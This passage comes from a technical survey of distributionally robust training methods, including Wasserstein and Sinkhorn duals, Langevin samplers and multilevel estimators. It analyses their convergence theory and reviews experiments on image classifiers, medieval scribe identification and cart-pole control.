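| PGD | 0.212 (14 s) | 0.344 (20 s) | 0.041 (12 s) |
| FGSM, a one-step attack | 0.231 (11 s) | 0.362 (6 s) | 0.063 (2 s) |
| GDMax, descent after an approximate inner search | 1.173 (24 s) | 1.036 (13 s) | 0.785 (7 s) |

PGD has the lowest mean error on all three data sets, but its lead over smoothing is much smaller than the standard deviations, which are between 0.06 and 0.11 for both methods. Liu and colleagues describe the same 20-step inner search for GDMax and PGD, which leaves GDMax's much larger errors unexplained.

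SDRO, a method based on the Sinkhorn distance, differs from Liu and colleagues' method in this experiment mainly in keeping the temperature τ fixed. The two methods' errors are identical to three decimals, so lowering τ, the step that the convergence theorem depends on, made no visible difference. SDRO took about eight times as long, probably because its time includes a search over nine settings.

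The experiment also departs from the theory. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption, and the method averages over eight random points near the end of a gradient search instead of sampling the whole neighbourhood. The tests use random noise, which does not measure the worst case.

Liu and colleagues also train γ and θ together for image classification. On noisy test images, their method classified 93.1 per cent of Fashion-MNIST and 86.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 92.6 and 86.4 per cent for GDMax.

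### What an inner oracle can deliver for convex losses

In *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) obtain a much stronger guarantee for a narrower class of problems. They require the loss to be convex in θ and equal to the maximum of J pieces, each concave in the data. They also assume an oracle, a subroutine that finds a nearly worst perturbation for one piece, one data point and a given transport budget. Each call is a concave maximisation, which standard methods solve, whereas Piat and colleagues' exact solver, also an oracle, has to solve a non-concave problem.

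Chen and colleagues show that the inner maximisation over distributions then reduces to dividing the transport budget among the n training points. For any given share of the budget, at least one optimal way to move a training point's mass uses at most two of the J pieces. The algorithm therefore tries every pair of pieces, searches for the best split of mass and budget between them, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier shared by all the points until their shares add up to the total budget. It can also merge the results into a worst-case distribution on at most n + 1 points.

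Training alternates between computing this worst distribution and taking a gradient step on θ. Chen and colleagues state that this procedure comes within δ of an equilibrium between trainer and adversary in a number of iterations proportional to 1/δ². The resulting θ is nearly optimal for the distributional objective itself, and the procedure uses no smoothing or pointwise proxy.

Convexity in θ also makes an inexact inner solution less harmful. If the solution falls short of the maximum by h, its gradient still gives a linear lower bound on the worst-case loss, at most h below that loss at the current θ. Liu and colleagues' example with the misleading gradient is convex in θ, so this bound holds there too (own calculation).

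Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, and a ReLU network may have exponentially many pieces. With 1,000 pieces, the algorithm would have to check 499,500 pairs for every evaluation at a training point. The method could still train a final linear layer on frozen features with a hinge loss. This loss is convex in the weights and, for two classes, has only two linear pieces (own calculation). The adversary would then perturb the features, as in Sinha and colleagues' dog-breed experiment.

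## What changes when the transport distance itself is smoothed?

So far, smoothing has approximated a maximum that nobody could compute. Adding the entropy term to the transport distance that defines the ball instead gives a different robust problem, in which the adversary has to spread its mass. The logarithm of an average is the exact worst case of this new problem.

### A distance with an entropy charge

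The Sinkhorn distance adds a charge for concentrated transport plans to the Wasserstein cost. Let ν be a reference measure on the data space, for example ordinary volume, and let η > 0 be the weight of the charge. Then

S_η(ρ0, ρ) = min over couplings π of { E_π[‖z − z′‖^q] + η KL(π, ρ0 ⊗ ν) },

where ρ0 ⊗ ν draws the starting point from ρ0 and the destination independently from ν. Researchers in optimal transport adopted the entropy term because it makes the distance between two given distributions much faster to compute. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, were the first, to their knowledge, to use it for the ball in a robust training problem. (The same three later wrote the paper on φ-divergences discussed above.)

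If ν is volume, any plan that sends mass to a single point has an infinite penalty. The training distribution ρ0 is therefore infinitely far from itself and lies outside every Sinkhorn ball centred on it. Every distribution inside such a ball has a density.

### From the ball to a logarithm of an average

To derive the dual, describe a transport plan by giving, for each data point z, the distribution π_z of its destinations. The adversary maximises the average of E_π_z[L(θ, z′)] over the data, subject to

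E_ρ0{ E_π_z[‖z′ − z‖^q] + η KL(π_z, ν) } ≤ ε^q.

With a multiplier γ on this constraint, the data points separate as they did for the Wasserstein ball. Each z then has its own problem:

max over π_z { E_π_z[L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖^q] − γη KL(π_z, ν) }.

This is the problem that led to the smoothed maximum, with the penalised loss in place of the loss, ν in place of the uniform distribution, and a temperature of τ = γη. The same argument gives its value, so the dual is

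min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε^q + γη E_ρ0 log E_ν[exp((L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖^q)/(γη))] }.

The penalised surrogate is now the logarithm of an average. Wang and colleagues prove that the dual value equals the worst case over the Sinkhorn ball. In the main case, they take the optimal γ and give each π_z a density proportional to the exponential above. Because the derivative in γ is zero at the optimum, the resulting plan satisfies the constraint and its expected loss equals the dual value. The loss only has to be measurable, not concave, continuous or bounded, but the worst case is infinite if the exponential has no finite average for any γ.

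### Gaussian noise, then reweighting

The exponent splits into L(θ, z′)/(γη) and −‖z′ − z‖^q/η. The second part contains neither γ nor θ, so it can go into the sampling distribution. Let K_z be the distribution with density proportional to exp(−‖z′ − z‖^q/η) relative to ν. For squared Euclidean cost on the whole space, with ν as volume, K_z is a Gaussian centred on z with variance η/2 in each coordinate. (Wang and colleagues use half the squared distance, which makes the variance equal to the entropy weight.) The dual becomes

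min over γ ≥ 0 of { γR + γη E_ρ0 log E_K_z[exp(L(θ, z′)/(γη))] },

where R is the budget left after paying for the noise. In the Gaussian case, R = ε² + (ηm/2) log(πη), with π here the number 3.14.

The constraint also simplifies to requiring that η times the average of KL(π_z, K_z) be at most R. The adversary thus starts from data with Gaussian noise added and reweights the noise towards high losses, within a Kullback-Leibler budget that all the data points share. If R = 0, it cannot reweight the noise, so robust training is ordinary training on noisy inputs. If R is negative, the ball is empty. For a 28 by 28 image and η = 0.01, this happens when ε is below 3.7, which is 40 per cent of the average Euclidean length of an MNIST digit (own calculation).

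The z² example shows how the problem changes with η. If all the data are at 0 on the whole real line, with q = 2 and ε = 0.1, the Wasserstein worst case is still 0.01. The worst-case Sinkhorn distribution is a Gaussian whose variance equals the worst-case loss (own calculation).

| η | Remaining budget R | Sinkhorn worst case | exp(R/η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | below 0 | ball is empty | – |
| 0.004 | 0.0012 | 0.0051 | 1.4 |
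| 0.002 | 0.0049 | 0.0080 | 12 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0093 | 0.0098 | about 10^20 |
| 0.00002 | 0.0099 | 0.00998 | about 10^215 |

The last column estimates roughly how many samples are needed, using Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule and the Sinkhorn constraint's limit of R/η on the average divergence. At a fixed R/η, the estimate therefore doesn't depend on the dimension or the shape of the loss, which is an advantage over sampling the smoothed pointwise maximum at a low temperature. But R/η grows without limit as η falls, so the estimate grows very quickly as the Sinkhorn problem approaches the Wasserstein one (own calculation).

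For a linear loss with slope vector a, smoothing the transport distance only changes the radius. Wang and colleagues work out this case. In the units used here, the worst case is the training loss plus √R‖a‖, whereas the W_2 ball adds ε‖a‖. The adversary shifts every point by √R in the direction that increases the loss fastest and leaves the noise unchanged. With m = 3072, η = 0.001 and R = 0.01, the shift has length 0.1 and the noise has a typical length of 1.24, so nearly all the movement is noise that has no effect on the average of a linear loss (own calculation).

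### How this differs from smoothing the pointwise maximum

| | Smoothed pointwise maximum | Sinkhorn dual |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on movement | a hard radius for each data point | a penalty on distance, from one shared budget |
| Sampling distribution, for quadratic cost | uniform on the perturbation set | Gaussian around the data point |
| Temperature | chosen directly | γη, so it changes with γ |
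| Multiplier | none | γ, to optimise or tune |
| What the formula gives | an approximation, from below, to the pointwise objective | the exact worst case over a different ball |

The Sinkhorn dual keeps the shared budget, so it avoids the gap between the pointwise and distributional objectives. However, it requires finding γ, and the radius no longer means what it does in the Wasserstein problem. With η = 1 and ε = 0.1 in the z² example, the noise alone gives an expected loss of 0.5, fifty times the Wasserstein worst case for the same ε (own calculation). The entropy relative to volume can be negative, so the Sinkhorn ball can include distributions outside the Wasserstein ball.

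Wang and colleagues also argue that the Sinkhorn adversary is more plausible, because a Wasserstein worst-case distribution is supported on at most n + 1 points, while most real data come from a continuous distribution. This is a good reason when the threat is natural variation, but a weaker one when it is a deliberate attack.

### How far the smoothed worst case falls short

Using a probability distribution as the reference makes it easier to compare the smoothed problem with the Wasserstein one at the same radius, because the entropy penalty is then never negative. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2022), in *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, fix a reference plan π0 that moves each z to a random destination. They penalise divergence from π0 with weight η in the constraint and weight τ in the objective. The temperature in their dual is τ + γη, and the transport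 cost stays in the exponent because π0 does not change with η.

Their approximation theorem requires a compact, convex data space with a non-empty interior, a Lipschitz loss, a cost of ‖z′ − z‖^q, and a reference plan with Gaussian-type or Laplace-type noise whose average transport cost C0 is below ε^q. Then, as τ and η fall to zero,

0 ≤ Wasserstein worst case − smoothed worst case ≤ a constant times mT log(1/T),

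with T = τ + γ̄η and γ̄ = 2 max|L|/(ε^q − C0), an upper bound on the best multiplier.

The proof starts from the best destination for each data point, computed with a slightly larger penalty on transport, and spreads the mass over a small ball of radius r around it. Spreading lowers the penalised loss by at most a constant times r and makes the entropy penalty finite, at about Tm log(1/r). Choosing r proportional to mT balances these two terms and gives the bound.

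The rate is the same one Piat and colleagues found for the smoothed pointwise maximum, but here the comparison is with the distributional objective itself.

For images, the conditions are restrictive. With m = 3072 and ε = 0.1, C0 stays under ε² only if the Gaussian reference noise has a standard deviation below about 0.0018 per pixel. If the noise uses half the budget and the loss is at most 2.3, γ̄ is 920, and η must be below about 10^−7 to keep its contribution to T under 0.0001 (own calculation).

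### The bias of a logarithm

Estimating the Sinkhorn dual from N samples per data point gives a value that is too low on average, as with the smoothed maximum. To leading order the bias is γηV/(2N), where V is the variance of exp(L/(γη)) under K_z divided by the square of its mean (own calculation). This bias shrinks faster than the random error of a single estimate, which is of order 1/√N, but averaging over many data points and training steps reduces only the random error.

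The direct remedy is to use a large N at every step. For a fixed γ and a loss that is bounded and both convex and Lipschitz in θ, Wang and colleagues show that stochastic mirror descent then needs on the order of 1/δ³ samples to come within δ of the optimum. It takes about 1/δ² steps, each using about 1/δ samples. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by measuring steps in a geometry that suits the parameter set.

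Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the low bias of a large sample at the average price of a small one. Write U for the sampled value, γη times the logarithm of the average of exp(L/(γη)). One gradient estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a training point z.
2. Draw a level ℓ between 0 and some maximum ℓ_max, with probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ).
3. Draw 2^ℓ perturbations from K_z. Compute U for all of them, and subtract the average of the two values of U for the first and second halves. At level 0, simply keep U.
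4. Divide by the probability of the chosen level and differentiate with respect to θ.

On average, the correction at level ℓ equals the change in the expected value of U when the sample size doubles from 2^(ℓ−1) to 2^ℓ. Adding the corrections over all levels therefore gives the expected value for 2^ℓ_max samples. With ℓ_max = 10, the estimate has the same bias as one computed from 1,024 samples, but uses 5.5 samples on average (own calculation).

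Large samples are rare, and their corrections are divided by that small probability. This doesn't make the estimate erratic because the corrections are also small, since both terms use the same perturbations. For the four losses 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1, U is 0.387 for the full sample and averages 0.343 over the two halves, which leaves a correction of 0.043 (own calculation). Wang and colleagues prove that the method needs about 1/δ² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the best possible rate for general convex stochastic problems. The number of samples held in memory hardly depends on δ, whereas the direct method stores about 1/δ.

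These rates are for a fixed temperature. V can grow exponentially with Δ/(γη), as in the earlier example of a loss with a rare high value. Multilevel sampling removes a factor of 1/δ from the sample count, but the exponential remains in the constant (own calculation).

### Searching for the multiplier

For a convex loss, the best value attainable at each γ is a convex function of γ, so a search can approach its minimum by repeatedly narrowing an interval of γ. Wang and colleagues call their procedure bisection, although it divides the interval into thirds, evaluates the objective at the two interior points and drops the outer third next to the worse one. Each evaluation requires training θ from scratch several times and keeping the best result.

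Narrowing the interval 0.1–100 to a width below 0.1 takes 18 rounds, or 36 evaluations. At a failure probability of 5 per cent per evaluation, each one requires six training runs, making 216 in all (own calculation). This is feasible for a regression but not for a large network, and without convexity in θ the search has no guarantee. Wang and colleagues' practical alternative is to fix γ and tune it like any other setting. The radius is then known only after training, which is also a drawback of Sinha and colleagues' method.

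They avoid updating γ and θ together because the gradient in γ becomes unstable when γ is small. Le analyses this joint update for the smoothed dual of the Wasserstein problem and keeps γ between two positive limits. An upper limit is easy to find, since the best γ is at most (V̄ − L_min)/ε^q, where V̄ is the dual objective at any choice of parameters and L_min is a lower bound on the training loss. With V̄ = 2.3, L_min = 0 and ε² = 0.01, the limit is 230 (own calculation).

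The lower limit on γ is harder to choose. Le shows that the best γ is at least the rate at which the loss grows relative to the transport cost far from the data, and suggests half the smallest such rate as the limit. But the convergence theorems assume that the loss grows more slowly than the lower limit times the cost. The suggested limit violates this assumption when the growth rate is positive (own calculation). Le concedes that the conditions may not be compatible and that a particular problem may need its own argument.

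Given such limits, the results cover two ways of training. In the first, the temperature and the perturbations stay fixed. If the temperature is low enough and the sample large enough, projected stochastic gradient descent ends within any chosen distance of the critical points of the Wasserstein dual, under the usual conditions on step sizes. Practitioners never take the limit, so this result matches what they do better than a theorem about the limit would.

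In the second version, the temperature at step k is proportional to 1/k, the step size is proportional to 1/√k, and the algorithm draws new perturbations at every step. This version assumes a squared transport cost and a weakly convex loss, one that becomes convex in θ after adding a fixed multiple of ‖θ‖². After k steps, a standard measure of how far the parameters are from being critical is of order log k/√k + b, where b is the sampling error allowed at each step. For convex losses, the gap between the objective and its minimum is of the same order.

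The tolerance b does not shrink, and Le gives no rule for how many samples are needed to achieve it. With Δ = 1, the schedule brings the temperature τ to at most 0.0004 after 1,000 steps, at which point the factor exp(Δ/τ) in the earlier sampling bound exceeds 10^1000 (own calculation). Le reports no experiments and calls the second algorithm a theoretical scheme.

### Importance sampling and constrained problems

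Importance sampling can also estimate the gradient with draws from distributions other than K_z. In *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026) draw perturbations from a Gaussian around each data point, weight each by exp((L − γ × cost)/τ), and normalise the weights to sum to one. They use the same weights to estimate the gradient in γ as the transport budget minus the weighted average cost.

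Leaving the transport cost in the weights can waste samples in high dimensions. Suppose the loss is constant, so an adversary has nothing to gain, and the penalty halves the variance of the Gaussian. Reweighting samples from the wider Gaussian to match the narrower one then takes about exp(0.097m) samples, which is about 16,000 for m = 100 and 10^129 for m = 3072. Sampling directly from the narrower Gaussian, as in the formula with K_z, makes all the weights equal (own calculation).

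One can also move the centre of the sampling distribution. For a linear loss with slope a, the worst-case distribution under quadratic cost is K_z shifted by a/(2γ). A Gaussian centred there needs no correction, so one sample gives the exact gradient in θ if that gradient does not vary with the input. For a neural network, one can choose the shift using the input gradient and correct for the error with importance weights. If the loss has a high peak elsewhere, the samples can miss it as easily as PGD does (own calculation).

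Villuendas and colleagues study constrained decision problems rather than neural networks. Their feasible sets, such as the possible traffic flows in a road network, are hard to project onto, so they use the Frank–Wolfe method, which avoids projection. At each step it minimises a linear function over the set, which for traffic means finding shortest routes, and then moves part of the way towards that function's minimiser. Their version averages stochastic gradients over time and confines γ to a bounded interval that they prove is wide enough.

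The theory assumes a twice differentiable, convex loss, compact sets of decisions and scenarios, and a transport cost comparable to the squared Euclidean distance. The smoothed objective is then convex and twice differentiable jointly in the decision and γ, and its stochastic gradients have bounded variance, so standard convergence analysis applies.

Their two tests are traffic assignment with uncertain congestion and a spanning-tree problem in which pairs of edges interact. In both, decisions based on the sample alone performed worse on new data than predicted, while the robust decisions performed better than predicted. Memory was a constraint even at modest size. For a graph with 50 vertices and 350 edges, 100 training scenarios and ten samples for each, a full gradient requires about 122 million random numbers, so they compute gradients on small batches. The convexity assumption also needs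 checking in the spanning-tree problem, because non-negative interaction costs can give a non-convex loss such as 2x_1x_2 (own calculation).

### Walking to the worst-case distribution

A sampler that reaches the worst-case distribution directly needs no weights and no logarithm. For each data point, the target density is proportional to exp((L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖²)/(γη)). Langevin sampling starts near z and repeats

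z′ ← z′ + s∇(L(θ, z′) − γ‖z′ − z‖²) + √(2sγη) × (standard Gaussian noise),

where the gradient is with respect to z′ and s is a small step size. After enough steps, z′ behaves like a draw from the target, and ∇_θ L(θ, z′) estimates the gradient for training. With η = 0 the noise disappears, and what remains is the inner gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues.

Two papers from late 2025 build training methods on this update. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the Langevin update as one of a family of samplers. Another sampler adds births and deaths. Samples in high-loss regions multiply and those in low-loss regions disappear, so mass can jump from one peak to another without crossing the valley. A third replaces the random noise with repulsion between samples.

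For the Langevin version, Xu and Zhu bound the total work to reach a gradient of expected size ϱ by m/ϱ⁶, up to logarithms. The outer loop takes about 1/ϱ⁴ steps, and each takes about m/ϱ² sampler steps. They assume that the objective is smooth in θ, that ∇_θ L is Lipschitz in the input, that the gradient estimates have bounded variance, and that the target is smooth and satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality. Under this inequality, the divergence between the sampler's distribution and the target shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the inequality's constant α.

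Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains the same 1/ϱ⁶ for a double loop of this kind. Jie Wang is also the first author of the 2021 Sinkhorn paper. He objects that Xu and Zhu's constant step size leaves an error that never vanishes. The current version of their theorem, however, makes the step size proportional to the inverse square root of the number of iterations, as his does.

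Wang also proposes a single-loop algorithm that updates θ before the sampler has converged. It keeps a current perturbation for every training point. At each iteration it picks a batch, moves each of the batch's perturbations by one Langevin step, and updates θ with a running average of the gradients. Wang claims 1/ϱ⁴ iterations in the introduction, but the theorem gives (1/ϱ⁶) × n/b for batches of size b. Each iteration handles b points, so the number of gradient evaluations grows with n (own calculation), which does not happen with the double loop. The theorem also assumes infinitely many perturbations per data point, but the experiments use finitely many.

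### Where the exponential went

All these rates contain α, and that is where the difficulty of the inner problem reappears. Wang shows that a loss with range Δ satisfies the inequality with

α = (2/η) exp(−4Δ/(γη)).

At Δ = 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the exponential is about 4 × 10^−18. For small error tolerances, Wang's bound on the number of Langevin steps is proportional to 1/α³, which contributes a factor of about 10^52 (own calculation). The guarantee is no better than the bound for blind sampling. Wang emphasises that Langevin sampling converges eventually without strong concavity, but it may need that, or something like it, to converge in a reasonable time.

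If γ > H/2, the target has a single peak and α is not exponentially small, but plain gradient ascent already finds the maximum. The paper's second bound is more useful because it allows some penalties below H/2, for networks whose slope is moderate but changes abruptly. Under this bound, for a loss whose slope never exceeds K, α shrinks roughly like 1/m and exponentially in K²/γ².

### Experiments on digits and photographs

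Xu and Zhu trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their samplers used eight perturbations per image. The table gives test error in per cent on clean images and under PGD attacks that cap the change to each pixel.

| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attack 0.15 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack 0.005 | CIFAR-10, attack 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
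| Ordinary training | 0.92 | 27.7 | 6.4 | 36.3 | 90.7 |
| Fixed penalty, as in Sinha and colleagues | 0.98 | 29.2 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 86.4 |
| Sinkhorn dual with multilevel sampling | 1.00 | 21.3 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 39.7 |
| Langevin | 0.92 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Langevin with births and deaths | 0.92 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 34.1 |

All three entropic methods are much more robust than the fixed penalty, but their clean error on CIFAR-10 is about twice as high. Births and deaths helped a little, though on MNIST the gain of 0.5 points is well within the variation between runs. The ranking on CIFAR-10 was the same under attacks limited in Euclidean length.

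The methods used different amounts of computation, which may explain some of the difference between the dual and the samplers. On CIFAR-10, the samplers took 20 gradient steps for each of eight perturbations, or 160 input gradients per image. The multilevel baseline stopped at level 4, so each draw used at most 16 perturbations, and 2.6 on average (own calculation).

The entropic methods also train on a lot of noise. With η = 0.05, as in both experiments, K_z has a standard deviation of 0.16 per pixel, and on CIFAR-10 the 20 Langevin steps reach that level (own calculation). Training on Gaussian noise alone is the R = 0 case of the Sinkhorn problem and needs no sampler. The error tables omit this case, so they do not separate the effect of the adversary from that of the noise.

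Xu and Zhu also ran a purely visual test in the 512-dimensional code space of a face generator. The sampler with births and deaths turned one face into several distinct variants that raised a gender classifier's loss, whereas gradient ascent gives only one.

Wang tested the single loop on the same two data sets with a three-layer convolutional ELU network. He compared it with Wasserstein training with a fixed penalty, under PGD attacks of limited Euclidean length. On MNIST the Sinkhorn networks made fewer errors at every attack strength. In his units the entropy weight is the variance of the noise. A weight of 0.1 was best against weak attacks, and a weight of 1 was best against strong ones. On CIFAR-10 a weight of 0.01 improved on the baseline, but training failed with a weight of 1, and accuracy on clean images fell to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing.

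The collapse is unsurprising, because a weight of 1 means noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise is about as long as the longest possible image (own calculation). The reported perturbation size is harder to explain. Wang tuned the methods to keep the distance between perturbed and original images within 4 per cent of the average image length, or about 0.37 on MNIST. But noise with a variance of 0.1 over 784 pixels has a typical length of 8.9 (own calculation), so either the samples were far from the worst-case distribution or the distance leaves out the noise.

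## How robust are the networks that these methods train?

For a deep network, accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss. Experimenters therefore measure something easier, and most of their measures can err only by overestimating the network's robustness.

### What each measure counts

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. It doesn't measure how the network classifies nearby inputs, but it should still accompany robustness figures, because a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. If 41 per cent of the test inputs have that label, the network's accuracy is 41 per cent with or without an attack.

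Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attacker has searched for a damaging perturbation of each one. If the search fails, the input counts as robust even if such a perturbation exists, so PGD accuracy is an upper bound on the true pointwise accuracy. AutoAttack is a stricter test. It combines attacks that use the network's gradients with attacks that use only its outputs, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails. Accuracy against several attacks together can be much lower than accuracy against each one separately. For example, a network with 70 per cent accuracy under one attack and 72 per cent under another may have anything from 42 to 70 per cent against both together (own calculation).

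Piat and colleagues also use random perturbations, and count an input as robust if the network classifies all N perturbed copies correctly. They consider this measure more representative than PGD accuracy if N is large, but concede that it may work less well in high dimensions. For the earlier linear loss with equal slopes and 8 features, a test with a million random draws at radius 0.3 is about as severe as an exact attack at 0.25. With 3,072 pixel values, a random test at 8/255 is only as severe as an exact attack at 0.4/255 (own calculation).

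Distributional accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all distributions in the Wasserstein ball. A distributional attack gives only an upper bound on it. The attacker may move some images further than ε, so a distributional accuracy of 45 per cent doesn't mean that 55 per cent of the images can be misclassified after a perturbation within ε.

The dual certificate is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With cross-entropy, it can be converted into a bound on the error rate. A network that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss there is at least log 2, or 0.69. The worst-case error rate is therefore at most the certified loss divided by 0.69. A certified loss of 0.07 guarantees an error rate of about 10 per cent or less, and one above 0.69 guarantees nothing about the error rate (own calculation).

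### Identifying medieval scribes

Piat and colleagues tested their sampled method on Avila, a data set about a twelfth-century Latin Bible. Each record describes the layout of a piece of text using 8 normalised features, and the task is to identify which of 12 copyists wrote it. There are 10,430 training records and 10,437 test records. The classes are very uneven, with 41 per cent of the records in class A and only five records in class B.

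The network has two hidden layers of 200 ELU units. Piat and colleagues trained it in three ways: ordinary training, PGD training with 40 ascent steps per attack, and their own method with τ = 0.0001. They trained each version for 1,500 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 100. The perturbation radius went up to 0.3 in the maximum norm. If normalising means scaling to unit variance, as it usually does, the adversary could shift every feature by 0.3 standard deviations at once.

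They plotted the accuracies against the radius and described the differences between the two robust methods as generally small. The sampled method had slightly better clean accuracy at moderate radii, and PGD training had slightly better accuracy under PGD attack. Results varied little between random initialisations, with the largest variation for ordinary training. The text gives 100 runs per setting, but the captions give 50. All runs used the same training/test split, so the spread does not include the effect of drawing different records.

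A slightly weaker adversary would produce the same pattern, because training at a smaller radius usually reduces clean accuracy less and gives less protection. On the linear loss with eight features, sampled training at radius 0.3 resembles exact adversarial training at about 0.24, because the samples miss the worst perturbation (own calculation). Plotting accuracy under attack against clean accuracy, instead of both against ε, would show whether the sampled method offers a better trade-off or only has the effect of a smaller radius.

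Each test also favours one of the training methods. The random-perturbation test draws from the same uniform distribution that the sampled method uses in training, and the PGD test repeats the attack that PGD training defends against. Piat and colleagues acknowledge the second bias. Taking the worse of the two results for each test record would have been fairer to both methods and closer to the true accuracy.

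At radius 0.3, networks trained with either robust method tended to assign records from classes C to H to class A. Those six classes hold 43 per cent of the records, so a network that always did this would have a clean accuracy of at most 57 per cent (own calculation). Piat and colleagues' explanation is that many of these records lie within ε of records in class A, and the network assigns whichever label is dominant in the neighbourhood. The five records in class B are far enough from the rest to keep their own label.

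Some of this loss is unavoidable. If two records with different labels are less than 0.6 apart in the maximum norm, their neighbourhoods of radius 0.3 overlap, and no classifier can be correct at every point in both (own calculation). A radius of 0.3 may be too large for this data set.

Piat and colleagues also computed an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its outputs can change per unit of distance. Under both robust methods, the bound fell as the training radius grew. Such a bound could guarantee that a label cannot change within a given distance, which testing with attacks cannot do. If the constant is at most Λ in Euclidean distance, the correct label's lead over any other label shrinks by at most √2·Λ per unit of distance. The corners of the perturbation set at radius 0.3 are 0.85 from the record, so with Λ = 1 a lead of more than 1.2 guarantees that the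 label cannot change within the set (own calculation).

### Eleven hours or 47 minutes

At ε = 0.3, PGD training took 47 minutes on one A100 GPU. The sampled method took 11 hours, 14 times as long, and achieved similar robustness.

The timing refers to the lower of the two sample counts that Piat and colleagues give, the 150,000 in their appendix rather than 500,000. The memory requirements support this. For a batch of 100, storing the hidden units' values in single precision takes 24 gigabytes with 150,000 samples and 80 gigabytes with 500,000 (own calculation), and an A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes. Using 500,000 samples would have required splitting each batch, which Piat and colleagues warn makes training drastically slower.

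The slowdown is small relative to the extra computation. PGD training computes about 41 gradients per record at each update, while the sampled method evaluates 150,000 perturbed copies, about 3,700 times as many (own calculation). The slowdown is much smaller than that because the copies can be evaluated in parallel, while the PGD steps have to run in sequence. In the same 11 hours, though, PGD training could have started each attack from 14 different points and kept the worst result, which would be a more demanding baseline than the single attack in the experiment.

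### Penalised training on digits and a balancing pole

In experiments from 2017, Sinha and colleagues compared a convolutional ELU network trained on MNIST with a fixed penalty γ against four others. One had ordinary training, and the other three were trained on one-step, iterated and projected gradient attacks respectively. To make the comparison fair, they trained with the penalty, measured the attained radius, and used that radius for the other adversaries. The iterative methods all used the same number of steps.

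All five networks classified at least 99 per cent of clean test images correctly, so clean accuracy does not distinguish them. Under PGD attacks, every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one. Sinha and colleagues found the penalised network the most robust, even against attacks in the maximum norm, although it was trained against Euclidean ones.

The penalised network's advantage depended on the size of the attack. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, which makes the adversary stronger, the methods became harder to tell apart. They also trained the rival heuristics against maximum-norm attacks. When the perturbations allowed in training were small, all the methods performed about equally well. When they were larger, the penalised network did better than the heuristics on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially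 in the maximum norm.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how far a penalised adversary moves the test images before the penalty for moving them outweighs the gain in loss. For the same penalty, the distance differed by orders of magnitude between the networks and was smallest for the penalised one. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the loss is stable and has small gradients around the images. It can also mean that the search stopped on a flat spot next to a steep slope, as in the earlier ReLU example, though this is less likely with ELU units and a large penalty. Another limitation is that the test uses the kind of adversary that the penalised network was trained against.

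The cart-pole experiment avoids that problem because no adversary chose the test conditions. An agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 400 time steps. During training, Sinha and colleagues shifted each simulated next state towards a lower reward, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance of the shift. To test the agent, they doubled or halved the mass and length of the pole and made gravity five times stronger or weaker.

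| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The figures are average numbers of steps over 1,000 trials, with standard errors of at most 5. Both agents reached the 400-step limit in the three easier environments. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, which Sinha and colleagues tentatively attribute to better exploration.

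These are large gains against a shift that the trainer had not specified. But the agent stored its estimates in a table, with 30 values for the pole's angle and 15 for its speed, rather than in a neural network, and it was compared only with an agent that had no robust training.

### Attacking publicly ranked networks

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under pointwise attack. In 2023, Bai and colleagues attacked its leading CIFAR-10 networks with a shared W_2 budget. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "lead-based" loss is the one described earlier, and the cut-off sets it to zero for misclassified images.

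| Attack | Maximum norm, ε = 8/255 | Euclidean norm, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, pointwise | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| W_2, cross-entropy loss | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| W_2, lead-based loss without the cut-off | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| W_2, lead-based loss with the cut-off | 45.46 | 61.69 |

With the cut-off, the shared budget lowers accuracy by a further 12 points in the maximum norm and 14 in the Euclidean norm. Some loss was expected because the networks had trained against pointwise attacks. This drop shows that a highly ranked network isn't necessarily as resistant to an adversary who can divide the budget unevenly.

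The third row shows that attack-based measures can overstate robustness. The true W_2 accuracy can't exceed the pointwise accuracy, so it is at most 57.66 per cent in the maximum norm. The attack without the cut-off gave 79.00 per cent, at least 21 points too high, because it wasted its budget on images that the network already misclassified. Without the AutoAttack result for comparison, one might have accepted the 79 per cent. The true figure may be well below even 45.46 per cent, since the best of these attacks still follows local gradients.

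The two columns are not comparable. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget (own calculation).

### A quick estimate of robust accuracy

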